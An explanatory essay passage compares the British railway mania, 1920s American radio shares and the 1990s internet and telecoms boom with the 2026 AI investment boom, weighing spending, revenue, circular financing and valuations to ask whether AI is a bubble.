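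Each company needed Parliament's approval so that it could force landowners to sell. The figures in the table come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

| Year | Miles that Parliament approved | Investment in railways | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2.4% |
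| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1 million | 5.7% |

At the height of Britain's railway mania, investors were spending more than twice as much on railways as the country spent on its armed forces. *Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell, 2010) uses another estimate, which puts railway spending in 1847 at 6.7 percent of GDP.

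Investment peaked two years after share prices, partly because of how the companies sold their shares. Someone who bought a £20 share might pay £2 at once and owe the other £18, which the directors would call for in instalments as construction went on. If the price of this partly paid share rose from £2 to £4, the buyer had doubled their money, although the full value of the share, including the £18 still owed, had risen only 10 percent, from £20 to £22. A 10 percent fall from £20 would have wiped out the buyer's £2.

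Campbell found that in 1845 shares in new railways gained, on average, 107 percent on their first day of trading when measured against the deposit, and about 7 percent when measured against the full cost.

By the end of 1845, shareholders in the new railways listed in London had paid in £15.6 million and still owed about £142 million, more than a quarter of a year's GDP. The railways made most of their demands for this money between 1846 and 1848. Some shareholders sold their shares to avoid paying, and others sold different shares to raise the money. Both pushed prices down.

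The boom ended for several reasons. By the autumn of 1845 interest rates had risen, the harvest was poor, and investors had begun to worry about calls for further payment on their shares. Quinn and Turner (2020), in *Democratising Speculation*, also point to hostile editorials in the major newspapers. Railway shares fell 18 percent between mid-October and the end of November. They kept falling for four years, through a financial panic in 1847 and disappointing results from the new lines. By October 1849 the best-known index of railway shares was 64 percent below its peak.

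The novelist Charlotte Brontë held railway shares that originally cost £50, once reached £120, and were worth £20 in late 1849. Owners of ordinary shares like hers lost the most, while people who had lent to the railways or sold their own lines to larger companies mostly did well.

Many people blamed the railways' poor returns on George Hudson, a magnate who had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) argues that fraud hid the poor returns for a while but didn't cause them. Official forecasts for the new lines had put profit at about 7 percent of the money invested. Construction cost about 50 percent more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40 percent lower than forecast, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40 percent.

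These errors compounded one another. A line planned to cost £100 needed revenue of £11.67 to earn £7, because £4.67 would go on running costs. If revenue was 35 percent lower, at £7.58, and running costs took half of it, £3.79 remained. On a line that had actually cost £150, that was a return of only 2.5 percent. By one estimate, the average dividend on ordinary railway shares between 1849 and 1858 was close to this, at about 2.8 percent.

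Historians disagree about whether investors could have known this in time. Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 they had enough information to see that the new lines could not, on average, pay the returns they expected. Promoters promised revenue of about £2,000 a mile, and investors were setting out to build over 20,000 miles of railway in about six years. That network would have needed revenue of roughly £40 million a year, but all Britain's railways took only £6.1 million in 1845.

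Campbell thinks shares in new railways were not obviously overpriced, given what people knew at the time. Even at the peak, a dividend of about 5.2 percent on the cost of construction would have justified their prices, and established railways were paying up to 7.2 percent. The two views are partly compatible, because each line could look like a reasonable investment even though there wasn't enough traffic for all of them.

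The forecast of 20,000 miles came true in about 1920. By 1852 Britain had just over 7,300 miles, so companies had built a little over half of what Parliament approved during the mania. Revenue also grew, from £6.1 million in 1845 to £26.4 million in 1860. Investors correctly expected Britain to want a much larger network, but they expected people to pay for it sooner than they did.

### American radio in the 1920s

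Americans clearly wanted to listen to the radio in the early 1920s, but it was unclear how anyone could charge them for it, since anybody with a receiver could pick up a broadcast. According to Weeks, manufacturers, newspapers, churches and schools subsidised most stations before 1924. RCA broadcast to sell radio sets, and department stores broadcast to attract shoppers.

In May 1924 the magazine *Radio Broadcast* ran a contest called *Who Is to Pay for Broadcasting and How?*, with a $500 prize for the best answer. Nearly 1,000 people entered. The winner proposed a tax on the vacuum tubes and crystals that listeners bought for their sets, but nobody who could have adopted the plan seriously considered it.

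Advertising came to pay for radio broadcasting. The telephone company AT&T began experimenting with selling airtime on its New York station, WEAF, in 1922. In September 1926 Lescarboura reported in *How Much It Costs to Broadcast* that programmes sponsored to build goodwill were solving the problem of how to fund broadcasting. That same year, RCA helped found the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), a national network.

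How broadcasting would make money was still partly an open question when RCA's shares cost $43 in January 1926, but much less so when they reached $568 in September 1929. That uncertainty can help explain the early enthusiasm, but the later price was mainly a bet on how much RCA would earn. At the peak, according to InternetNews' *More Lessons Of History*, the shares cost 72 times the company's annual earnings. Even if RCA had paid out everything it earned, a buyer at that price would have received only 1.4 percent a year, so the price made sense only if profits were going to grow enormously.

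The shares rose fivefold in the last 18 months alone. *Stock Market Bubble Burst and a Grim Era Began*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes how banks pressed dubious securities on their depositors and wealthy investors formed "stock pools" to manipulate prices. Many people bought with borrowed money. Rappoport and White's *Was there a bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?* found that the interest charged on loans secured by shares behaved as one would expect in a bubble. Other economists have argued that American shares as a whole were not overpriced in 1929.

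The whole stock market crashed in October 1929, after the Federal Reserve had made it harder to borrow to buy shares, and the Great Depression followed. Radio did not set off the crash. By July 1932 the Dow Jones index had lost 89 percent of its value. The same percentage fall would have taken RCA's shares from $568 to about $62. They fell to $15, so RCA did much worse than the market, but most of the loss would have occurred even if investors had judged radio no more harshly than any other industry.

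Some histories give RCA's peak share price as about $114 instead of $568, apparently because they adjust for a share split. By either measure, the price didn't recover until the 1960s. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that RCA was by then earning most of its money from television.

Despite the Depression, the share of American households with a radio rose from about 40 percent in 1930 to 83 percent in 1940. The people who had expected a radio in every home were proved nearly right within a reasonable time, but shareholders had paid too much for the leading company.

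### The internet and telecoms in the 1990s

The internet mania consisted of two booms. Internet companies sold shares to pay for websites and advertising, while telecoms companies borrowed heavily to build the networks that would carry the traffic.

The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, closed at 1,005 on August 9, 1995, the day the browser company Netscape went public. It peaked at 5,132 on March 10, 2000, and had fallen to 1,185 by September 23, 2002, erasing $4.4 trillion in market value. Someone who bought the index on Netscape's first day and held on was still 18 percent ahead at the bottom, about enough to cover inflation, while people who bought later bore the heavy losses.

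Goldfarb and Kirsch call the story behind internet shares "get big fast". A company would lose money to attract customers, its costs would fall as it grew, and profits would follow. In February 2000 the stock market valued the online toy shop eToys at $7.7 billion, 35 percent more than Toys "R" Us, the leading chain of toy shops. In 1999 eToys had sold $30 million of toys, about as much as Toys "R" Us could sell in a day.

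Many of the people judging claims about the internet were new to investing. By 2000, recent entrants made 40 percent of all venture capital investments, up from 10 percent in the early 1990s. Customers of the online retail broker E*Trade were over seven times as likely to buy shares with borrowed money as customers of the traditional broker Merrill Lynch.

Executives at WorldCom, a telecoms company that owned one of the largest internet networks, said for years that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days. This had been roughly true for a while in 1995 and 1996, but for the rest of the decade traffic doubled about once a year. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about a thousandfold in 1,000 days, while traffic that doubles every year takes ten years to grow that much. A company that planned its network around the faster rate would be right to expect enormous demand, but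 could go bankrupt years before that demand arrived.

Companies spent on the order of $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States. Equipment makers supplied some of the money. Lucent, a large American manufacturer, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecoms company that bought Lucent's products. When a supplier funds its own customers in this way, it is called circular financing. It makes demand look stronger than it is, because the supplier reports a sale immediately but gets its money back only if the customer succeeds. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, and Lucent lost a customer and much of what it had lent.

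It is hard to say what ended the boom in internet shares. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates six times between June 1999 and May 2000, and many internet companies were running out of cash. Once investors stopped supplying more cash, companies that deliberately ran at a loss couldn't survive.

The network companies took longer to fail. Too many of them had built on the same routes, so the price of capacity collapsed while their debts stayed the same. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. WorldCom filed in July, after admitting that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investment. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time. As with Hudson's railways, the fraud hid the problem but didn't create the surplus capacity.

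Lenders and employees lost as well as shareholders. Noam reports in *The Fundamental Volatility of the Digital Economy* that telecoms companies defaulted at a much higher rate than companies in other industries, and that telecoms employment fell enormously, by more than technical progress could explain.

Much of what people predicted about the internet eventually happened. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) notes that Google and Facebook went on to make large profits from advertising. The chief executive of eToys had expected traditional shops to disappear soon, but in 2024 online sales were still about a sixth of American retail sales. Toys "R" Us did close its American shops, partly because of its debts, but not until 2018, 17 years after eToys had closed.

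### How the three compare

| | British railways | American radio | Internet and telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rise in share prices** | More than doubled in under three years | 13 times in under four years (RCA) | 5 times in under five years (Nasdaq) |
| **Fall from the peak** | 64% in four years | 97% in under three years | 77% in two and a half years |
| **Source of the money** | Partly paid shares | Shares, many bought with loans | Shares, and for the networks also debt and suppliers' loans |
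| **What set off the fall** | Higher interest rates and a bad harvest, then calls for money | A crash of the whole stock market | Higher interest rates and companies short of cash |
| **Who lost most** | Owners of ordinary shares | Late buyers, especially those in debt | Late buyers, and lenders to telecoms companies |
| **What remained** | About 5,000 miles of new line by 1852 | Stations, a national network and research on television | Cable, software and experienced staff |
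| **What people got right** | Britain would want some 20,000 miles of railway | Radio would enter most homes | Shopping, news and work would move online |
| **What they got wrong** | How soon it would pay | How much RCA would earn | How soon it would pay, and which companies would profit |

Krugman (2025) writes in *Technology Bubbles* that enthusiasts in the railway mania were right about the technology's potential, but that this didn't bring the profits investors expected. The same is true of the radio and internet manias. A sceptic can fairly cite all three to argue against a high share price, but the technology didn't fail in any of them.

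However, people remember these three manias partly because their technologies succeeded, so they aren't evidence that the technology behind a mania usually succeeds. Radio is also a poor precedent for investors losing faith in a technology, because the whole market fell along with radio shares. The railways and the telecoms networks are better examples, because the new capacity itself earned less than its builders had expected.

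### Perez's theory of crashes and golden ages

The economist Carlota Perez argues that such crashes are a normal stage in the spread of a technology. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s, based on mechanised industry, railways, steel and electricity, cars and mass production, and information technology. Each takes about half a century to spread. In the first half, called installation, investors fund many competing companies and build too much infrastructure, leading to a bubble and a crash. Governments and businesses then adapt their rules and habits to the technology. In the second half, called deployment, the technology spreads through the whole economy and often brings a golden age.

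British railways fit the theory quite well. After the crash of the late 1840s, the economy grew fast and fairly smoothly for about 25 years, and railway revenue more than doubled in the 1850s. According to the theory, a crash might help because it leaves the infrastructure cheap and shifts control from people who want quick gains to people who run businesses.

The main objection to Perez's theory is that she fitted it to five cases whose outcomes she already knew. Financial crashes are also so common that a theory of this kind would almost always seem to fit. Britain had panics in 1825, 1837, 1847, 1857 and 1866, about one a decade, so about three would have occurred during the spread of any technology that took 30 years, whether or not they were related to it.

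Perez also leaves the timing flexible, allowing the period between the crash and the golden age to last a few years or more than a decade. After the 2008 crisis, she treated the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of the same turning point. She may be right, but this means the second crash did not count against her theory, even though it came when a reader of her 2002 book might have expected a golden age.

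Radio and the internet also spread widely before their crashes. Two in five American households had a radio by 1930, and about half of American adults were online in 2000. The railway mania of the 1830s is also hard to reconcile with Perez's theory, since share prices fell but investors kept building and eventually made a profit. Odlyzko complains that standard works on business cycles and the spread of technology leave this mania out or misrepresent it. Perez could answer that it belongs to an early stage of installation, but if her theory can assign every boom to some stage, it is of little use for predicting the next one.

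Her theory is therefore more useful for suggesting how a crash might help a technology spread than for predicting that it will. Five cases, all of them technologies that succeeded, provide no base rate for what happens after a crash.

### Whether bubbles pay for useful infrastructure

Some people argue that society gains from bubbles. In *Boom and Bust*, Quinn and Turner list three ways this might happen. A bubble can encourage more people to start companies, its technology can lead to further inventions, and it can pay for projects that sensible investors would have refused to fund in full. William Janeway, a successful venture capitalist during the internet boom, argues that several valuable technologies would not have been developed without bubbles.

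A bubble pays for infrastructure only if the money reaches the builders. Railway shareholders paid for their shares in instalments, and that money went directly into construction. But when one speculator sold RCA shares to another, RCA received nothing. Although a high share price can help a company raise new money, most of the trading in 1929 did not fund radio stations. Radio is therefore the weakest of the three cases for the argument that bubbles pay for infrastructure.

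The fall in share prices is also a bad measure of what society lost. Most of the $4.4 trillion in market value that the Nasdaq lost had never been spent on anything, and some of what buyers lost went to the people who had sold to them before the fall. The waste was the labour and materials spent on things that nobody needed, such as surplus cable. Some of the companies' spending was a transfer rather than waste, such as the sum on the order of €100 billion that European phone companies paid governments for mobile licences.

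For the railways, a rough calculation supports the defenders of bubbles. Investors put about £180 million into railways in the ten years after 1843. If that money earned 2.8 percent a year, when good companies elsewhere paid about 4 percent, the shortfall was about £2.2 million a year. The whole network took £20.5 million in fares and freight charges in 1855. The country would therefore have gained overall if passengers and businesses valued the service at more than about 11 percent above what they paid. That seems likely, since the alternative was often a slow coach or a canal boat.

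But this compares the railways with having no railways at all. In *Democratising Speculation*, Quinn and Turner conclude that the mania was a deeply inefficient way to build a national network and much too wasteful to be considered useful. Better planning could have served the same towns with fewer lines. Investors might also have built many of the lines without a mania, but more slowly. The fair comparison is with that slower construction, and nobody knows how much it would have produced.

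A gain to passengers does not compensate shareholders such as Brontë, who wrote that the railways had deprived many people "almost of their daily bread".

The damage from a crash depends largely on how the boom was financed. Losses on shares fall on their owners, whereas bad loans can make banks fail and harm people who never invested. British railway companies raised much of their money from shareholders, and although the panic of 1847 was severe, the financial system survived it. American railways later borrowed heavily by selling bonds. When investors stopped buying them, many railways went bankrupt and caused one of New York's biggest banks to fail, which led to the panic of 1873. Quinn and Turner cite estimates that banking crises since 1970 have cost between 15 and 25 percent of a year's GDP.

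*The Dot-Com Bubble* (Quinn and Turner, 2020) suggests that the internet boom could have been useful, because its collapse did only modest economic damage. It adds that the mild outcome may have made investors and the authorities complacent about the housing bubble that followed. Even a small effect would matter. If complacency raised the probability of a banking crisis by 5 percentage points, and such a crisis costs 20 percent of GDP, the expected cost is 1 percent of GDP. In the United States in 2000, that was about $100 billion, roughly the cost of all the long-distance fibre.

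## Whether the AI investment boom is a bubble

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Whether the boom is a bubble depends on the companies' future earnings, which depend on how much customers will pay for AI over the next decade.

### Spending, revenue and share prices

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft and Meta lead the spending. Their capital spending, which goes to long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84 percent more than a year earlier, and more than four-fifths of what they spent in all of 2024.

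The table shows their plans for the year alongside their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending. The cash figures come from a *Financial Times* report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
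| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Much of this money goes to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, and net profit of $65.3 billion.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is at the other extreme. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. By the end of November its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, but *Fortune*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that they had hardly grown in two months.

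Investors were already uneasy. Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent after its results, and Amazon's fell 7 percent. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. The investment site 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. These falls are large, but well short of the 40 percent drop that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash.

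### How much revenue the spending needs

The simplest argument for a bubble is that spending is far ahead of revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American AI data centres will need $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* compares this with 2.2 percent for American railways in the late 1800s, the next most expensive case. Britain's railways took more, averaging about 4.3 percent of GDP from 1844 to 1848, though that boom was shorter.

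Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry would need revenue of about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to earn the expected return on this investment. He puts the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion a year, and that would have to grow by roughly 80 percent every year to reach the target. This comparison overstates the growth the industry needs, because other companies sell AI too. If the industry's current revenue were $300 billion, it would need to grow by about 52 percent a year, which is still very fast for an industry of that size.

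Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, made a similar case in a discussion published as *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026). The industry has spent more than $1 trillion since 2024 and plans to spend about $6 trillion through 2030. Bernstein put its revenue so far at a little under $300 billion and said it would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion.

The size of this gap depends on which spending the revenue has to justify. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simplified test of whether AI spending pays:

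revenue ≥ *C*/*L* + *O* + *rK*

Here *C* is the cost of the assets and *L* is their useful life in years, so *C*/*L* is one year's share of the cost. *O* is the running costs, *r* is the return investors require, and *K* is the money invested.

The table applies this test to Bernstein's two totals, with a required return of 10 percent. It assumes that two-thirds of the money buys computing equipment, which is Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for a typical site, and that the rest buys buildings and power connections that will last 30 years. It excludes running costs, which are large.

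| Life of the computing equipment | Yearly revenue needed on $1 trillion | Yearly revenue needed on $6 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $333 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| 5 years | $244 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 8 years | $194 billion | $1.2 trillion |

If Bernstein's $300 billion is a yearly figure, it is close to what the first trillion dollars of spending requires before running costs. The enormous gap appears only when critics compare today's revenue with spending that is mostly still planned. Companies can cancel those plans if revenue disappoints, which would limit their own losses but hurt suppliers whose share prices reflect the expected orders.

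Some money may also be counted twice in the $300 billion. If OpenAI spends a customer's payment on cloud computing, both OpenAI and the cloud company report that money as revenue.

Researchers disagree about the equipment as well. According to LIMS's *AI's double bubble trouble*, the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren estimate that only about a third of the spending goes on short-lived assets, but that chips stay useful for the most advanced work for only about three years. These differences nearly cancel out in the table's calculation, and the first trillion would need about $233 billion a year.

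### How fast revenue is growing

The main reply to Bernstein is that revenue is growing quickly. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud sales rose 39 percent from a year earlier to $46 billion. Microsoft's grew 48 percent, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Anthropic has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Will Financing Bottleneck AI Compute* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at less than $9 billion in November 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh gives a combined figure of $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. If OpenAI accounted for about half of that, Anthropic's revenue grew more than fivefold in under a year.

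Businesses also say they will keep buying AI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73 percent expected to raise it. But technology executives have reasons to want bigger budgets. Many of them expected to wait years for a payoff, and their finance departments may be less willing to wait.

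OpenAI's recent pause is a warning that the growth may not last. OpenAI added almost nothing in two months, whereas a company growing by 80 percent a year would have added about 10 percent. But two months is too short to show a trend, and some of OpenAI's customers may have moved to Anthropic.

### Whether the funders can still afford it

In 2025, people often answered warnings of a bubble by saying that rich companies were paying for AI with profits from advertising, software and online shopping. That October, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said the boom was funded mainly by shareholders' money rather than loans, so a fall in prices would not necessarily spread to the financial system. Realtid's *IMF* contrasts his remarks with the fund's more worried tone a year later.

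That reply has since become weaker. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies generated a record $542.9 billion in cash from their operations but spent $556.9 billion on long-lived assets, leaving a shortfall of $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. They also cut share buybacks by 83 percent.

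In the latest quarter, the same five companies spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS, and only Microsoft covered its spending. Bank of America's analysts think the largest cloud companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027 and fall $163 billion short of covering it.

These companies are not close to failing. LaC News24 reports that seven large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, earned a combined net profit of $141.6 billion in the third quarter, up 20.8 percent. A company can report a profit while running short of cash because it pays for a chip at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. The companies could have avoided the nine-month shortfall by spending 2.5 percent less. On Bank of America's forecast, they would have to cut spending by 14 percent to avoid a shortfall in 2027.

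Some of the spending would be harder to cut. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that cloud companies increasingly rent data centres from separate companies that borrow to build them. A cloud company's own debt then looks low, even though the data centre carries a lot of debt and its lenders rely on the rent. He says these arrangements "transform rather than eliminate risk". They also make it hard to see who would lose money in a crash, which reminds him of the lending behind the 2008 financial crisis.

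Ordinary borrowing has grown too. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Large cloud companies now account for 10 percent of the world's new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider relatively safe), up from less than 1 percent in 2024. The largest companies' profits are still a good reason to expect them to survive a crash, but those profits no longer justify assuming that only shareholders would lose money.

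### Deals in which suppliers fund their customers

Some AI companies buy chips and computing with money from the companies that sell them, a practice called circular financing. The IMF examined 14 such deals, all since 2023, in its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*. According to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026), they involved about $300 billion in equity investment, $650 billion in debt and $1.4 trillion in promised purchases. Adding these sums together could count some money twice, because the investment and loans may later pay for some of the purchases.

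These deals can cause several losses at once, a danger the IMF calls wrong-way risk. Suppose a cloud company buys a $10 billion stake in an AI developer, guarantees $5 billion of its loans and builds data centres for the $20 billion of computing that the developer has promised to buy. If the developer fails, the stake is worthless, the lenders demand their $5 billion, and the data centres have lost their main customer.

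The deals also make demand harder to judge. According to *The economics of the AI boom* (Bahure, 2026), Nvidia talked of investing $100 billion in OpenAI but stopped at $30 billion. OpenAI buys computing that runs on Nvidia's chips, so if it spends the $30 billion on computing, part of that money will return to Nvidia as sales.

But circular financing doesn't prove that demand is artificial. The equity in the IMF's 14 deals could pay for only about a fifth of the promised purchases. The AI companies must get the rest from customers, lenders or new investors. If customers provide it, the suppliers will have made a sensible early investment.

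The suppliers are also stronger than Lucent was when it lent to Winstar in the 1990s. Nvidia's quarterly profit is more than twice its $30 billion stake in OpenAI. The IMF found that the investors in these deals were generally financially sound, but that their money had gone to only a handful of companies, so the failure of one could hurt many investors.

The IMF has become more concerned about circular financing as the deals have grown. In April 2026 it described their effect on financial stability as "modest". In October it warned that such deals, together with rising debt, could make a fall in AI shares worse. To illustrate the danger from debt, it cited Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to bet on a few AI companies. After the fund lost money in July, its lenders demanded more collateral and it had to sell holdings.

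### Share prices compared with earnings

Critics also point to how much of the stock market depends on a few companies. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, a working paper from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reports that seven technology companies made up 36.9 percent of the S&P 500 index of large American companies in October 2025, up from 12.3 percent in 2015. If the share prices of all seven fell 40 percent and nothing else changed, the index would lose about 15 percent.

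Concentration makes a crash more damaging, but it doesn't show that prices are too high, because a few companies may also earn an unusually large share of the profits. Storm's own figures suggest they do. Between November 2022 and October 2025, AI-related shares accounted for over 70 percent of the rise in the index and nearly 80 percent of the growth in its earnings.

A better test compares prices with earnings. The Shiller ratio divides the price of the S&P 500 by its average earnings over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. It rose above 40 in November 2025, compared with a record of 44.19 in December 1999. The IMF estimated in October 2025 that shares were about 10 percent too expensive, compared with 20 percent before the internet crash, according to Portfolio's *Vészjósló figyelmeztetés* (2025). By both measures, shares were cheaper than at the peak of the internet boom, but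 only slightly by the Shiller ratio.

The Shiller ratio exaggerates how expensive fast-growing companies are. Suppose a company's earnings have grown 20 percent a year for ten years, and its shares cost 20 times its latest earnings. Its average earnings over the decade are about half the latest figure, so its Shiller ratio is about 40. A company whose earnings grew 5 percent a year, with shares that also cost 20 times its latest earnings, would have a Shiller ratio of about 25.

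The boom itself inflates current earnings. If a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips that last five years, the chipmaker reports the full amount as revenue immediately, but the buyer spreads the cost over five years, at $20 billion a year. Their combined profits look strong while purchases continue. If the purchases stop, the chipmaker loses that revenue, while the buyer still has up to four years of costs to report.

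AI share prices probably didn't rise much relative to profits in 2026. In July, Bernstein and Ryan Cummings wrote in *Updating our AI Bubble Call* that AI shares had risen roughly 25 percent since the previous October. Profits at the seven technology companies in LaC News24's count rose 20.8 percent in the year to the third quarter, and many AI shares have since fallen. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different companies, and it depends on profits that the chip purchases have inflated.

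### A prediction of collapse, one year later

Storm predicted in December 2025 that the AI bubble would pop, and gave four reasons:

- AI companies' revenue will not grow enough, because competition will push prices down while the cost of running the models rises.
- They will have to borrow enormous sums to buy chips that may be obsolete in two or three years.
- Shortages of workers, equipment and power connections will prevent them from building data centres fast enough.
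- Larger models will bring smaller and smaller improvements and will remain untrustworthy.

The prediction about borrowing has come true, though nobody yet knows whether the chips will lose their value so quickly. The revenue prediction is still unresolved. OpenAI's losses support it, but the growth of Anthropic and the cloud companies counts against it.

Shortages have caused some delays. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies delivered data centre capacity late, but spending elsewhere kept rising. This reason also partly conflicts with the first, because if nobody can build data centres fast enough, there is less risk of having too many, and the owners of existing ones can charge more.

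Of Storm's claims, the one about the models now looks weakest. Less than a year after Storm's paper, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But a proof earns almost nothing, so Storm could still be right about what AI will earn, even if the paper is wrong about what AI can do.

Storm wrote that the end would come "rather sooner than later" but gave no date, so the autumn fall in share prices only weakly supports the prediction, and another year of growth would be only weak evidence against it.

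### The four conditions for a bubble

Goldfarb and Kirsch found four conditions that made past technology bubbles more likely. AI clearly meets the first, uncertainty about who will profit. In the discussion with Krugman, the economist Jason Furman said that customers can easily switch between AI models, and that an AI model will even help them move to a competitor. Google's search engine was different, because nearly everyone used it. He added that older models are good enough for most purposes, which limits what companies can charge for new ones.

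The second condition is that the public can buy shares in companies that depend on the technology. Until recently, AI only partly met this condition. Investors could buy Nvidia, but a share in Microsoft or Amazon was mostly an investment in other businesses, and the leading AI developers were private. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026 in the largest such sale on record, and Anthropic and OpenAI have filed to go public.

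Public trading can also end a bubble. Bernstein and Cummings point out that pessimists can bet against listed shares, and that employees and early investors can usually start selling six months after a listing. If SpaceX set the usual six-month wait, its employees and early investors became free to sell in December 2026.

AI also meets the third condition, a widely shared story about the future. In this story, machines will soon do most mental work, and whoever builds them will earn an enormous profit. Investors have paid for the story alone. Storm notes that Safe Superintelligence, a company with no product or sales, raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion.

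The evidence on novice investors, the fourth condition, is mixed. Krugman remembers bars showing financial news instead of sport in the late 1990s and television programmes about reselling houses before 2008. He sees no similar obsession now, and most of the spending comes from established companies. But Realtid reports that small savers have been buying funds that use borrowed money to multiply the gains and losses on AI shares. Single-company shares have risen from 16 to 28 percent of such funds since 2024.

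AI therefore meets three of the conditions and part of the fourth, and it meets the second more fully than it did a year ago. This makes a bubble more likely but doesn't show that one exists. Bernstein and Cummings found that about half as many companies went public over the past five years as during the internet boom between 1995 and 2000, and that the recent ones were about twice as large on average.

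### Where the boom looks strong and where it looks weak

Wang and Chen argue that asking whether AI as a whole is a bubble is too crude, because chipmakers, data centres and start-ups earn money in different ways. They examine each layer of the industry separately and conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts. The table gives their main points for five of the layers.

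| Layer | What supports its value | What could go wrong | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High profits and more demand than supply | A few customers place most of the orders, and may order extra during shortages | Profit margins and the number of customers |
| Data centres | Long-term demand for computing and power | Owners build too many, or the debts outlast the equipment | Length of contracts, useful life and type of financing |
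| Models | Rapid growth in users and sales | High computing costs and cheaper rivals | Profit after computing costs, and how many customers stay |
| Applications | Products that become part of a company's daily work | Products that merely repackage another company's model | Whether existing customers spend more each year |
| Start-ups | A small chance of a very large success | High valuations without sales | Quality of revenue, and the price at which they next raise money |

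Chipmakers look strongest, since Nvidia kept 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit in its latest quarter. The large cloud companies, which Wang and Chen treat as a separate layer, are also fairly strong because they can use spare computers in their other businesses. A developer with one data centre and one tenant can't do that, so it is more exposed, especially if it borrows for longer than the chips stay useful.

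Companies that make AI models are growing fast and losing a lot of money. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to Anthropic's plans for new data centres. Lenders provided much of it before the company's revenue jumped, and so far their bet looks good. But in October 2026 Anthropic lowered the valuation it was seeking for its initial public offering as its losses widened, according to Reuters reporting cited in BetaKit's *Why economist and author Kyla Scanlon thinks the AI bubble will pop*.

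Application companies and start-ups will probably have the widest range of outcomes. A product that a hospital has built into its records system is hard to replace, whereas customers can easily drop one that only passes questions to another company's model. Falling model prices would hurt the companies that make the models and help application companies, which buy them.

Wang and Chen's division is useful because one answer doesn't fit the whole industry, but their paper is a review that proposes tests and doesn't measure how overpriced each layer is. The layers also depend on each other. Nvidia's revenue comes mostly from other companies' capital spending, and part of the cloud companies' revenue comes from model makers that still rely on investors. So the chip layer's profits, though real, aren't independent evidence that customers will pay enough for AI to cover its cost. If the model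 makers had to cut their orders, chipmakers could quickly lose sales.

### What a crash would show

A crash wouldn't prove that prices had been unreasonable. Furman argues that a small chance of one company dominating the economy can justify a very high price. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of being worth $10 trillion and otherwise becomes worthless. A price of $1 trillion would be fair, but buyers would still lose everything nine times out of ten, and people who had called it a bubble would usually seem to have been right.

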